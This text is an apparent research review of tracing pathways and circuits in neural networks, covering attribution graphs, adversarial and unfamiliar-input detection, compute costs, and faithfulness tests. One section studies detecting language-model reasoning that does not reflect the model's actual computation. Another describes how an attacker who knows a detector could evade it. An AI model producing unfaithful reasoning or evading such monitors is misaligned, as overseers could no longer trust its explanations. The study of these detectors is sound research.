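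Patel and colleagues use a simpler method that ignores the graph's edges. The language model GPT-5 mini describes each feature using five texts that activate it and the words it promotes or suppresses. The model then sorts the descriptions of the 50 most influential features into named groups, adds the remaining features in batches, and finally merges or removes groups. Processing a small graph costs about five cents.

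They tested this on 100 two-step prompts like the Dallas question, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. In the graphs of Gemma-2-2B, the method found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 cases. It missed the relevant features in two others, and in the last case the pruned graph contained no such features. Suppressing these supernodes lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their activations raised it.

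The task is easy for the annotator, GPT-5 mini, which receives the prompt and can presumably identify Dallas as a city in Texas. The interventions show that the features it grouped do affect the answer, but other tasks give it less information. On arithmetic prompts, the labels were too coarse to show the structure that researchers already knew about. Patel and colleagues also annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia. A language model selected ten for human review, and two of these proved interesting. In one, the model under study predicted "Fork" after "the highway begins to follow the North", and features for rivers were active although the prompt didn't mention water.

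Patel and colleagues also compared their automatic supernodes with human-made ones on 15 graphs. In one test, a language model read a supernode's description and had to pick which of ten features belonged to it. It was right 81% of the time for the automatic supernodes, using the top 50 features, and 67% for the human-made ones. This test favours the automatic supernodes because the method built them from the same kind of feature descriptions. In a second test, the language model had to pick out texts that activate the supernode, and it scored 82% for both kinds.

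### Detecting adversarial images

A network labels an adversarial image differently from the original, so the pathways for the two images must differ somewhere. Wang and colleagues compared the DGR gates of original and adversarial images in VGG-16. The gates were similar in the lower layers, but in the higher layers the adversarial images' gates diverged from the originals' and became more like the gates typical of the new class.

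They then trained classifiers to distinguish adversarial images from normal ones by their gates. The AUC was between 0.88 and 0.92, depending on the classifier and the amount of training data. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random adversarial image a higher adversarial score than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1.

Wang and colleagues found that the paths separated clearly when an attack changed a tabby cat's label to "car wheel", but were almost indistinguishable when it changed the label to "tiger cat". Untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label, usually end in a similar class, so the team tested only attacks that aim for a randomly chosen class.

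Qiu and colleagues compare an image's effective path with the pathway of its predicted class:

similarity = (connections on the image's path that are also on the class pathway) / (connections on the image's path)

In LeNet, nearly all normal test images had a similarity of 1, and most adversarial images scored lower. In AlexNet, every attack reduced the similarity most in the middle layers, where the convolutional layers meet the fully connected ones.

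The detector also traces a second effective path, starting from the class the network ranks second. For an adversarial image, this is often the original class, so the second path matches that class's pathway unusually well. The detector calculates a weighted sum of the first path's similarities to its class pathway in each layer, subtracts a weighted sum for the second path, and flags images with a low result.

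| Network | Attack | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | Untargeted | 0.92–0.95 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | Most untargeted | 0.85–0.86 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Most untargeted | 0.88–0.89 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | Targeted | 0.94 |

The exception was an attack called BIM, which repeatedly adjusts every pixel. It lowered the AUC to 0.82. The targeted attack was easier to detect, probably because reaching a specific class requires a larger change. The detector also worked on types of attack missing from its training data. But at an AUC of 0.85, the detector still rates an adversarial image as less suspicious than a normal one in 15% of random pairs.

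### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An input can also be unusual because it is unlike anything in the training data, as when a network trained on faces receives an image of a house number. Kroeger and Bindschaedler detect such inputs by how rare their cluster paths are. They reduce each layer's activations to the six summary statistics described earlier and group these statistics with a Gaussian mixture model, which represents each cluster by a probability distribution. They then count how often each path occurs in the training data. If a new input's statistics are too improbable in some layer, the method replaces that layer's cluster number with −1. It flags the input if its complete path is rarer than a set threshold.

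They tested this on three image classifiers, each with seven kinds of unfamiliar input. The table gives the average AUROC, which is the same measure as AUC:

| Method | CelebA faces | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster paths | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Highest class probability | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| ODIN, which adjusts the input and the probabilities | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbors | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

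Kroeger and Bindschaedler chose the number of clusters using 10,000 images from Random Images, which is also one of the seven test sets. This overlap probably has little direct effect on the averages. Even if Random Images had a perfect score, the other six sets would still average about 0.965, compared with 0.97 for all seven. The indirect effect could be larger, because several of the other sets also contain everyday photographs, and a number of clusters that suits Random Images may suit them too. Two of the sets are pure noise, which a deployed classifier would seldom receive.

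With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, the method missed only 6% to 7% of unfamiliar ones. But if only one input in 1,000 were unfamiliar, that threshold would cause about 50 false alarms for every correct one.

### Attackers who know the detector

These results don't show whether detection would work against an attacker who knows how the detector works. The attacks that Wang, Qiu and their colleagues used try to fool only the classifier. An informed attacker could search for an image that minimises

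classification loss + c × suspicion

where the first term is low when the network gives the wrong label, the second is the detector's score, and c sets the balance between them. Effective paths make this harder because connections enter or leave the path abruptly, so the score has no useful gradient. But an attacker could use a smooth approximation, as researchers do when they train on/off masks.

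Experience with other defences gives reason for caution. Qiu and colleagues mention MagNet, an earlier detector that other researchers defeated by making slightly larger changes to the image. They also cite a 2018 study of defences meant to withstand informed attackers. After that study, researchers regarded only one defence as effective: adversarial training, which includes adversarial images in the training data.

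Class pathways may still force an attacker to make larger changes, since the image must produce the wrong label through connections that the wrong class normally uses. A large union makes the attack easier because it contains more of these connections. An attacker who will accept any similar class may not need to know about the detector, as the tabby cat example shows. Kroeger and Bindschaedler warn that revealing a model's internal behaviour could help attackers. The published AUCs are therefore best read as results against attackers who ignore the detector.

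### Checking a model's written reasoning

Researchers have also compared pathways with the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. This text can be convincing without reflecting how the model reached the answer. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, look for such cases with a method called CIE-Scorer:

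1. In each sentence, select a few tokens about which the model was uncertain and whose replacement changes the sentence and what follows.
2. Trace an attribution graph for these tokens, and use a graph neural network to turn it into a list of numbers.
3. Make a second list for the sentence by averaging the model's activations in layer 15 over its tokens, and convert it to the same format with a small MLP.
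4. Build two graphs of the whole text, one from each set of lists, with sentences as nodes. Edges connect consecutive sentences and those with similar lists.
5. Find the matching between the two graphs that leaves the smallest differences in nodes and edges. If the remaining distance exceeds a threshold, flag the reasoning as unfaithful.

The method agreed with human labels in 69% to 78% of cases, depending on the dataset, when tested on reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in logic, general knowledge, mathematics and biology. A language model that graded the text against a rubric agreed with them in 53% to 74% of cases. A detector trained on biology worked about as well on logic questions as one trained on logic. Detectors transferred much less well to or from mathematics, where they usually had less than half the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of a detector trained on the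 target dataset.

Shen and colleagues train the graph neural network and the MLP on the human labels, so that the distance in step 5 becomes small for reasoning labeled faithful and large for the rest. The distance therefore doesn't directly measure how far the text departs from the computation. The second list also comes from the model's activations, not from an independent reading of the text. Comparing the method with a detector trained on those activations alone would show how much the attribution graphs add.

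The labels are also limited because annotators looked for visible signs, such as steps that justify an answer chosen in advance or don't connect to the question. The 78% accuracy therefore measures agreement with careful readers, who may miss reasoning that is coherent but false. A stricter test would plant the cause of the answer, such as a hint hidden in the prompt, and check whether the method flags reasoning that never mentions that cause.

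## What the preprocessing costs

Merging the pathways of a whole class means tracing every training image in it, so a trace that takes a minute can grow into months of computing. A researcher pays for some work once per model, such as clustering the activations or training a transcoder. Other work comes back with every input, and the results also take up storage. For n inputs, the computing time is

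total = cost per model + n × cost per input

so an expensive preparation is worthwhile only if people use it often. The times below come from very different machines, from a laptop to a server with eight GPUs, so a difference of two or three times between papers means little.

### Clustering

Kroeger and Bindschaedler derive the cost of cluster paths from five quantities: the number of inputs N, the number of analysed layers L, the number of clusters per layer K, the number of activations per layer d, and the number of k-means iterations I. Finding the nearest of K centres for one input takes K × d subtractions and squarings. Each iteration repeats this for all N inputs, and k-means runs for I iterations in each of L layers. The one-time cost is therefore

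O(NLKdI)

where O means that the cost grows in proportion to the product, ignoring constant factors. The ten restarts are one such factor, and they make the clustering take ten times as long. Afterwards, the method has to keep only the centres, which takes O(LKd) storage.

Suppose N is 10,000, L is 4, K is 20 and d is 768. The centres take up 4 × 20 × 768 = 61,440 numbers. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors must store every activation, which is 10,000 × 4 × 768 = 30.7 million numbers. At four bytes per number, the centres take 0.25 MB and the activations take 123 MB. The ratio is N / K, or 500, and it grows with the training set because more images add activations but no centres.

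Deep k-Nearest Neighbors uses H hash tables to avoid comparing a new input with all 30.7 million numbers. The tables group the stored activations so that similar ones tend to fall in the same bucket.

| | Cluster paths | Deep k-Nearest Neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | O(NLKdI) | O(NLHd log d) |
| Storage | O(LKd) | O(NL(d + H)) |
| Extra work for a new input | O(LKd) | O(LHd log d), plus comparisons with the candidates found |

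Preparing the nearest-neighbour method can take less computation than running k-means. Kroeger and Bindschaedler give an example with K = 25, I = 1,000, H = 200 and d = 512, in which the k-means factor K × I is 25,000 and the nearest-neighbour factor H × log d is only 1,800. But 1,000 is the most iterations they allow, and k-means stops earlier if the assignments settle. If it stopped after 72 iterations, the two factors would be equal. For a new input, the clustering method clearly needs less computation. In the example with 768 activations, finding the nearest centres takes 61,440 steps, while 200 hash tables need about 5.9 million before any comparison begins.

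These formulas leave out running the network, which both methods require and which can take far longer than the clustering. On a MacBook Pro, Kroeger and Bindschaedler needed nearly an hour and a half to run 150,000 ImageNet images through their vision transformer, and less than two minutes to cluster the results. The transformer took longer because it needs more multiplications. It applies the roughly 85 million weights in its 12 blocks to each of 196 image patches, which takes about 17 billion multiplications per image. Clustering takes at most 1.5 billion per image, even if all ten restarts run for the full 1,000 iterations. For the small hair-colour network, clustering took longer than running the network. Running 10,000 faces took under 20 seconds, and clustering them took under 30.

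The storage figure also covers only what is kept at the end. Standard k-means reads all the recorded activations in every iteration, so they must stay available until it finishes. For the 150,000 ImageNet images, the activations come to about 500 million numbers, or 2 GB, while the final centres take up 0.6 MB.

### Selecting a pathway for one image

For image classifiers, the best direct comparison of selection methods dates from 2019. Qiu and colleagues timed their effective path against the learned gates of Distillation Guided Routing:

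| Network | Learned gates | Effective path | Effective path, last layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 106.4 s | 1.43 s | 0.43 s |
| ResNet-50 | 406.3 s | 68.3 s | 0.83 s |

The gates are slow because each image needs its own round of training, but the algorithm may not account for the whole difference. Wang and colleagues used 30 training steps, so if Qiu and colleagues did the same, each step took about 3.5 seconds on AlexNet and 13.5 seconds on ResNet-50. That is much longer than one pass through either network should take on a GPU, even in 2019, which suggests a better implementation could have been considerably faster.

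These differences matter most when a researcher wants class pathways. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images. At the speeds in the table, tracing them one at a time through ResNet-50 would take 15 years with learned gates, 2.6 years with full effective paths, and 12 days with the last layers only. Qiu and colleagues merged full paths from the whole training set, so they presumably traced many images in parallel.

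Contribution scores need less computation. Khakzar and colleagues' gradient method scores all neurons together by running the network once per image, forward and then backward. Integrated gradients take 50 such runs. Measuring each contribution exactly would mean removing every neuron in turn, which takes about 4,000 runs for VGG-16 even if one removes whole channels. Computing the Shapley value, which averages a neuron's effect over every combination of the other neurons in its layer, is infeasible because a layer with 64 channels has 2^63 combinations, or about 9 × 10^18.

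Relevance propagation is also fast, since it needs one forward and one backward pass. Xie and colleagues extracted the critical decision paths of 1,000 images in 2.6 seconds for their smallest MNIST network, 35 seconds for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and 60 seconds for VGG-16 on ImageNet classes. With the comparison to the abstract paths included, the ImageNet network took 120 seconds for structure-based coverage and 203 seconds for activation-based coverage. The simplest older measure, the share of neurons that the images activate, took 30 seconds.

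Those times exclude the preparation, in which Xie and colleagues extract a path for every training image. At the same speed, this would take about half an hour for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Clustering the paths then reduces the work for each test image. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so with four clusters per class, a test image needs four comparisons instead of 5,000. Activation-based coverage also searches each cluster for the most similar training image, which is probably why it was slower on four of the five networks.

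Methods that test each connection separately take more compute. ACDC runs the model again for every edge it tries to cut, and GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, so a complete search can take about 32,000 forward passes over the whole set of prompts. Edge attribution patching scores all the edges with two forward passes and one backward pass. With integrated gradients and five steps, it needs five backward passes and six forward passes, because the last of the five blended inputs is the clean prompt, which then needs no separate forward pass.

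The gap widens quickly with model size because the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. GPT-2 small has 156 components, counting its heads and MLP layers. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,056, so it would have about 1.5 million edges, and each test would also take longer. The gradient methods would still need the same few passes, so they are useful for picking candidates for the slower tests.

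### The pixel-pathway array

Following every pixel forward makes storage the main problem. Lyu and colleagues give each pixel its own grid of values in each feature map, because a pixel spreads to more positions as it goes up. The first 3 × 3 filter spreads it over 3 × 3 positions and the second over 5 × 5. For one 32 × 32 image after the second convolutional layer of VGG-16, which has 64 feature maps, the array holds

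32 × 32 × 64 × 5 × 5 = 1,638,400 numbers

or 6.6 MB at four bytes each. The layer's ordinary activations are only 65,536 numbers, 25 times fewer. Further up, the array grows to about 17 million numbers, or 67 MB, in layers with 256 feature maps of 8 × 8 positions. That is still manageable for one small image, and Lyu and colleagues used a workstation with 128 GB of memory and a 16 GB GPU. They calculated the pathways in advance and stored them before doing any analysis.

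The method needs too much memory for a 224 × 224 photograph, the usual input size for VGG-16. The photograph has 50,176 pixels, and by the last convolutional layer each pixel has a 12 × 12 grid in each of 512 feature maps. The array for this layer alone would hold 3.7 billion numbers, or 14.8 GB, and calculating it requires the previous layer's array, which takes another 10.3 GB. The two arrays together don't fit on the GPU that Lyu and colleagues used.

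Handling a few pixels at a time would solve the memory problem but wouldn't reduce the amount of computation. In that last layer, an ordinary run applies the filters at 14 × 14 = 196 positions. The trace applies them at 10 × 10 positions for each of 50,176 pixels, which is 25,600 times as many. This rules out tracing every pixel's pathway in large collections of ordinary photographs, though one could trace a sample of pixels or treat small patches as single inputs. Lyu and colleagues concede that their algorithm "might be complex and energy-consuming".

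### Training transcoders

With language models, the largest one-time cost is usually training the transcoders. In early work on small models this was modest. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports runs of about 30 minutes for GPT-2 small and 3.5 hours for Pythia-1.4B on a single A100 GPU, and the circuit studies that followed cost almost nothing by comparison. Covering every layer of a newer model takes much more:

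| Model | Transcoders | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Cross-layer, 65,536 features per layer | 17 hours on 8 H100s (136 GPU-hours) |
| Gemma-3-4B | Ordinary, one for each of 34 layers | about 60 hours on 8 H100s (480 GPU-hours) |

The Llama figures come from *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, and the Gemma figures come from Yang and colleagues' study of images and text. The Llama transcoder was trained on 300 million tokens. Yang and colleagues used a similar amount of data, with about 295 million text tokens from documents, plus 216,000 images of 256 tokens each and their accompanying text.

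A cross-layer transcoder can be much larger than the model it imitates. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers, a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, and a little over one billion weights. An encoder or decoder with 65,536 features therefore has about 134 million weights (65,536 × 2,048). With 16 encoders and 136 decoders (16 × 17 / 2), the transcoder has about 20 billion weights. Ordinary transcoders of the same width would need 16 encoders and 16 decoders, or 4.3 billion weights.

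Storing the training data takes even more space. The inputs and outputs of every MLP layer for 300 million tokens, at two bytes per number, would fill about 39 TB. *CLT-Forge* therefore compresses the stored activations, and it splits the features across GPUs so that no single GPU has to hold the whole transcoder. The resulting transcoders explain roughly 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, so the error nodes remain substantial.

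The time for a single successful run also understates the total compute, because researchers first have to find settings that work. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) puts most single-layer runs at about three hours on an H200 GPU, but the runs and searches for one layer of Gemma 3 4B took about 300 hours. Searches for another transcoder design took 225 to 350 more. Training five transcoders on all layers of the same model took about 140 hours, or 28 each, which is far below the 480 GPU-hours in the table. The compute needed depends heavily on the design, the number of features and the amount of data, so a GPU-hour figure for a transcoder is of little use without those details.

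Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a cross-layer transcoder can require a large up-front investment. They argue that the clearer graphs justify it, since the same transcoder can be reused for every later prompt. This argument is reasonable for a model that many people study, but less convincing for one that its developer replaces after a few months, because the new model needs new transcoders.

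### Drawing, labelling and checking

Once the transcoders exist, drawing a graph is fairly quick. Yang and colleagues needed 20 minutes on one H100 for a simple question about an image. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), which traces a circuit for each prompt, reports 5 to 10 seconds per prompt for GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on CPUs, and about a minute for Gemma-2 2B on an A100.

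To find out what the nodes mean, Yang and colleagues collected the texts and images that activate each feature. For a graph with about 1,000 features, this took 20 H100-hours, 60 times as long as drawing the graph. If every question involved new features, then after 24 questions this step would have used more GPU time than the training. They also prepared maps showing which part of a picture each image token represents. With 256 tokens in each of 28,000 images, they needed about 7 million maps, which took only two hours to compute but fill about 2 TB of storage.

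Some of this work can be shared between graphs. *Circuit Insights* (2025) makes one pass over 24 million tokens, which takes about 5 hours on an A100 and can be used for all later analyses. It stores only the active features, which takes about 12 GB per layer for transcoders with some 16,000 features. Storing the zeros too would take nearly 800 GB per layer at two bytes per number. Analysing the inputs that activate 1,000 features takes another 8 hours, and examining the features' effects on 15 possible next tokens takes 12 more.

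Automatic labelling takes a similar amount of compute. The pipeline in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* used one language model to explain about 51,000 signals from three small models and another to judge the explanations. It ran for about five days on machines with four L40S GPUs each.

Checking a trace can be the most expensive step of all. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026) gives separate times for OLMo-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, on a single A30 GPU:

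| Step | Time for 100 inputs | Time per input |
|---|---|---|
| Score the edges | 2 hours 10 minutes | 78 seconds |
| Extract traces of 26 sizes | 50 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Check the traces against the model | 32 hours | 19 minutes |

The check is slow because it removes edges and runs the model again for each of the 26 sizes. For all 5,000 inputs in the study, scoring and extraction take about six days, and checking takes about 66 days. Checking fewer sizes, or a random sample of the inputs, would cut the checking time in proportion. It seems a mistake to drop the check altogether to save time, since the traces are the quicker part to produce.

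### What the savings give up

Analysing fewer layers helps some methods more than others. A backward trace can stop early and skip the work for all lower layers, but it then can't show how those layers produced the evidence. Stopping early can also miss some unusual inputs. Qiu and colleagues' detector needed only the last three layers of AlexNet for most attacks, but needed a fourth layer for randomly generated images. With clustering, using 4 of the vision transformer's 13 possible layers reduces storage and k-means time, but the whole network still has to run for every image.

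Running fewer inputs shortens preprocessing. Kroeger and Bindschaedler used about 100 training images per ImageNet class, along with the validation set. At their speed, the full training set would have taken about 12 hours on the laptop. A sample is usually enough to find common paths, but it can miss rare ones. If one image in 20,000 follows a certain path, a random sample of 10,000 has a 61% chance of missing it. A detector that treats unseen paths as suspicious would then raise a false alarm on a normal image that followed that path.

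Smaller summaries save storage at every stage. Replacing 768 activations with six statistics cuts the record for 10,000 inputs and four layers from 30.7 million numbers to 240,000, but loses which unit was active. For their vision transformer, Kroeger and Bindschaedler kept one list of 768 numbers per layer rather than one for each of the 196 patches. This makes the record almost 200 times smaller, but loses where in the image a layer detected something.

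Yang and colleagues save work by examining only the features in the graph being studied, usually fewer than 2,000 out of about 5.6 million. That makes sense when there are only a few questions to answer. Someone who wants to search the whole model, for example to find every feature related to medical advice, would still have to process the rest.

Using the model's own neurons removes the need to train transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues note that the other steps of their method also work with neurons, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* is subtitled "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise". If that holds widely, much of the training reproduces units that the model already has. Researchers who use neurons mainly lose the shorter graph that a cross-layer transcoder gives when several layers repeat the same signal, and they still have to label and test the neurons.

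## Whether traced pathways match the computation

Researchers test whether a network relies on a traced pathway by changing parts of the network. A pathway can pass one test and fail another, so calling it "faithful" means little unless the researcher names the test.

### Four tests

A pathway predicts the output if someone who knows only the pathway can work out the network's answer, or how the answer will change. It is sufficient if the network still gives the same answer when a researcher removes everything outside the pathway. It is necessary if the network no longer gives that answer when the researcher removes only the pathway. It is minimal if it is sufficient and removing any one of its parts would make it insufficient.

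A small network with two redundant routes shows how these tests can disagree. The input x feeds two units, R and S, which both compute ReLU(x). The output is 1 − ReLU(1 − R − S), the OR gate from earlier. The last column of the table uses an AND gate, ReLU(R + S − 1), for comparison. The input x is 1, and removing a unit sets its activation to 0.

| Units kept | Output of the OR network | Output of the AND network |
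|---|---|---|
| R and S | 1 | 1 |
| R only | 1 | 0 |
| S only | 1 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

In the OR network, the route through R is sufficient because it gives the right output by itself, but it isn't necessary because the route through S gives the same output. The two routes together are necessary but not minimal. So no pathway through this network is sufficient, necessary and minimal at once. In the AND network, each route is necessary but not sufficient.

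The direction of patching matters for the same reason. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes noising from denoising. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test necessity, and denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test sufficiency. If the corrupted input to the OR network is 0, noising R leaves the output at 1, while denoising R raises it from 0 to 1.

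In language models, a necessary set of connections can be much smaller than a sufficient one. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traced how four models handle the difference between living and non-living things. The sufficient circuits were often large, but patching only the 20 highest-ranked edges in the full model brought its score below 0.1, where the intact model scores 1.

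The methods in earlier sections have faced the four tests very unevenly:

| Methods | Prediction | Sufficiency | Necessity | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster paths | Yes, with a random forest | No | No | No |
| Learned gates and masks | For one circuit's mistakes | Yes | Yes | Size penalty only |
| Contribution scores | No | Yes | On pixels only | In WASD, one neuron at a time |
| Effective and critical decision paths | No | Critical paths only | Critical paths only | No |
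| Information flow routes | No | Yes | In a later version | No |
| Patching, ACDC and attribution patching | For circuits traced by hand | Yes | Yes | Through circuit size |
| Attribution graphs | For the effects of interventions | For graphs of neurons | For groups of features | No |

Researchers have evaluated attention rollout and diffusion pathways through other kinds of comparison, but not with any of the four tests. Even passing the sufficiency test doesn't prove that a pathway matches the computation, because a pruned network may reach its answer through neurons that were inactive in the intact network.

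### What replaces the removed parts

To remove, or ablate, a unit, researchers replace its activation with another value, usually zero, the unit's average, or its value on another input. Using zero deletes everything the unit carries, including any constant signal that later layers rely on. Using the average or a value from another input keeps what is common to the inputs and deletes only what varies. The average can also be a value that no input produces, such as 5 for a unit whose activation is 0 on half the inputs and 10 on the other half.

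Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, for each of ten two-option questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the same 12 activations with their values from other capital questions hardly changed the preference. The neurons' typical activation was about 2.5 and varied by only about 0.12 between questions. The model relied on this signal to answer, but there is no evidence that the signal carried information about a particular city.

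The choice of replacement is one of six that Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) identify in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Researchers also choose how finely to divide the model, whether to cut nodes, edges or whole paths, which token positions to change, whether to destroy or restore the signal, and whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it. No two of the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared made all the same choices.

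Miller and colleagues then retested the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, which had kept 87% of the logit difference in the original test. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised this percentage, and the median was well over 100% at the circuit's own token positions. Replacing activations with values from other prompts instead of averages lowered the percentage, as did ablating at every token position. Some combinations of these choices gave results below 0%, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

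The measured match between circuit and model even depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%, but averaging the two prompts' percentages gives 138%. Results also varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

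Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They returned to the small program-running transformers on which ACDC had seemed to fail. In one of them, an edge carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. The edge belongs to the circuit if removing it means setting its value to zero, but not if it means substituting the value from another input. When they used the same definition to find and judge the circuits, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered them perfectly. For the IOI circuit, zero ablation suits someone who wants to include the model's decision to output a name, while mean ablation suits someone who only wants to know how the model chooses between the names.

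Researchers have since proposed ways to make the choice less arbitrary. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, replace a component with the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest expected loss. This avoids treating damage caused only by an unsuitable replacement as evidence that the component matters. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes stating a distribution of interventions. A random mask determines which internal units to swap, a random second input supplies the replacement values, and the score measures how well the explanation matches the network over many draws.

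Evaluations can also inflate a circuit's score by keeping edges that are not part of the circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of a selected component, including edges the discovery algorithm rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

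*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), fixed many of these choices so that researchers could compare circuit-finding methods. It covers four tasks: IOI, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and a small model trained to contain a known IOI circuit. Each prompt comes with a counterfactual prompt that supplies the replacement activations.

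The score for a circuit C in a model N is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. If m is −2 for the fully ablated model, 4 for the intact one and 2.5 for the circuit, then f is 4.5 / 6, or 75%.

Because f depends on the size of the circuit, Mueller and colleagues plot it at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and f = 1, and 0 is best. If a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, f can rise above 1, for example to 1.5. This raises CPR but makes CMD worse, so CMD is the better measure of whether a circuit behaves like the model.

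The table shows some of the CMD scores. The column for the known circuit instead shows the AUROC for distinguishing the circuit's edges from the others, so higher is better there.

| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | IOI, Llama | Easy ARC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
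| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Learned masks | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average over both measures. Exact patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2, perhaps because it needs so much compute that it was run on fewer examples, and because testing edges one at a time doesn't show the effect of removing many together. Information flow routes also did badly, but the benchmark disadvantages them because it scores methods on finding what differs between two prompts, and they use only one.

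The benchmark is a weak test of minimality because its areas use a linear scale of circuit size, so circuits with more than a fifth of the edges take up 80% of the range. A method whose circuits were useless up to 5% of the edges and perfect from 10% would have a CMD of only about 0.07. In GPT-2 small, 5% is about 1,600 edges, already too many to read. This may explain why Bayat Makou and colleagues got the opposite result with EAP-IG. On a copying task in Pythia models with more than 160 million parameters, they compared circuits of the same size, typically less than a tenth of the edges. EAP-IG's circuits kept 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's kept 79% to 99%.

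Later work has improved on the baselines in some respects. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on the benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports that a method based on the geometry of the answer tokens achieved scores comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG.

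*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares circuits from its own method, JuntaLearner, with published circuits from another method, MAttr, on 12 combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits exceeded the full model's performance. JuntaLearner did better on CMD, averaging 0.24 compared with about 0.92 for MAttr, and on a necessity score that the paper adds.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

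More than one circuit can do well on all these measures. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this in networks small enough to check exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible circuit by itself, and 85 gave perfect answers.

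Next they tried to interpret each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate. XOR has several equivalent forms, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". On average, about 536 interpretations fitted each circuit's activations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm's intermediate steps should. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

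As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but still left more than one. In a larger network that distinguishes the digits 0 and 1, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. The whole network qualifies as a perfect circuit, and so does a smaller circuit with a harmless extra unit. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so a circuit can match them all fairly easily.

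*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found similar results in GPT-2. The researchers learned one circuit for IOI, then trained another with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. Each circuit produced the right name every time when all other edges were set to zero. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

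Chen and colleagues conclude that no part of the model is indispensable for the task, but their data also suggest a common core. Across 20 runs with the overlap penalty, 11 edges appeared in every circuit, whereas random circuits of the same size would almost certainly share none. A circuit of 11 edges common to independent runs was over 90% accurate by itself, and three of those edges gave 86.7%. When the search couldn't use these three, it found no good circuit for the whole task, but it did find good ones after the researchers split the prompts by the order of the names. The task may therefore involve more than one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) criticises standard methods for assuming that each task has only one.

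The three edges form a chain from the input through the first MLP layer and one attention head to the output. Cutting any one of them in the full model left accuracy above 99%, but cutting any two lowered it to about 31%, well below chance. Since cutting one edge already breaks the chain, the drop in accuracy after the second cut must come from other routes that use the same edges.

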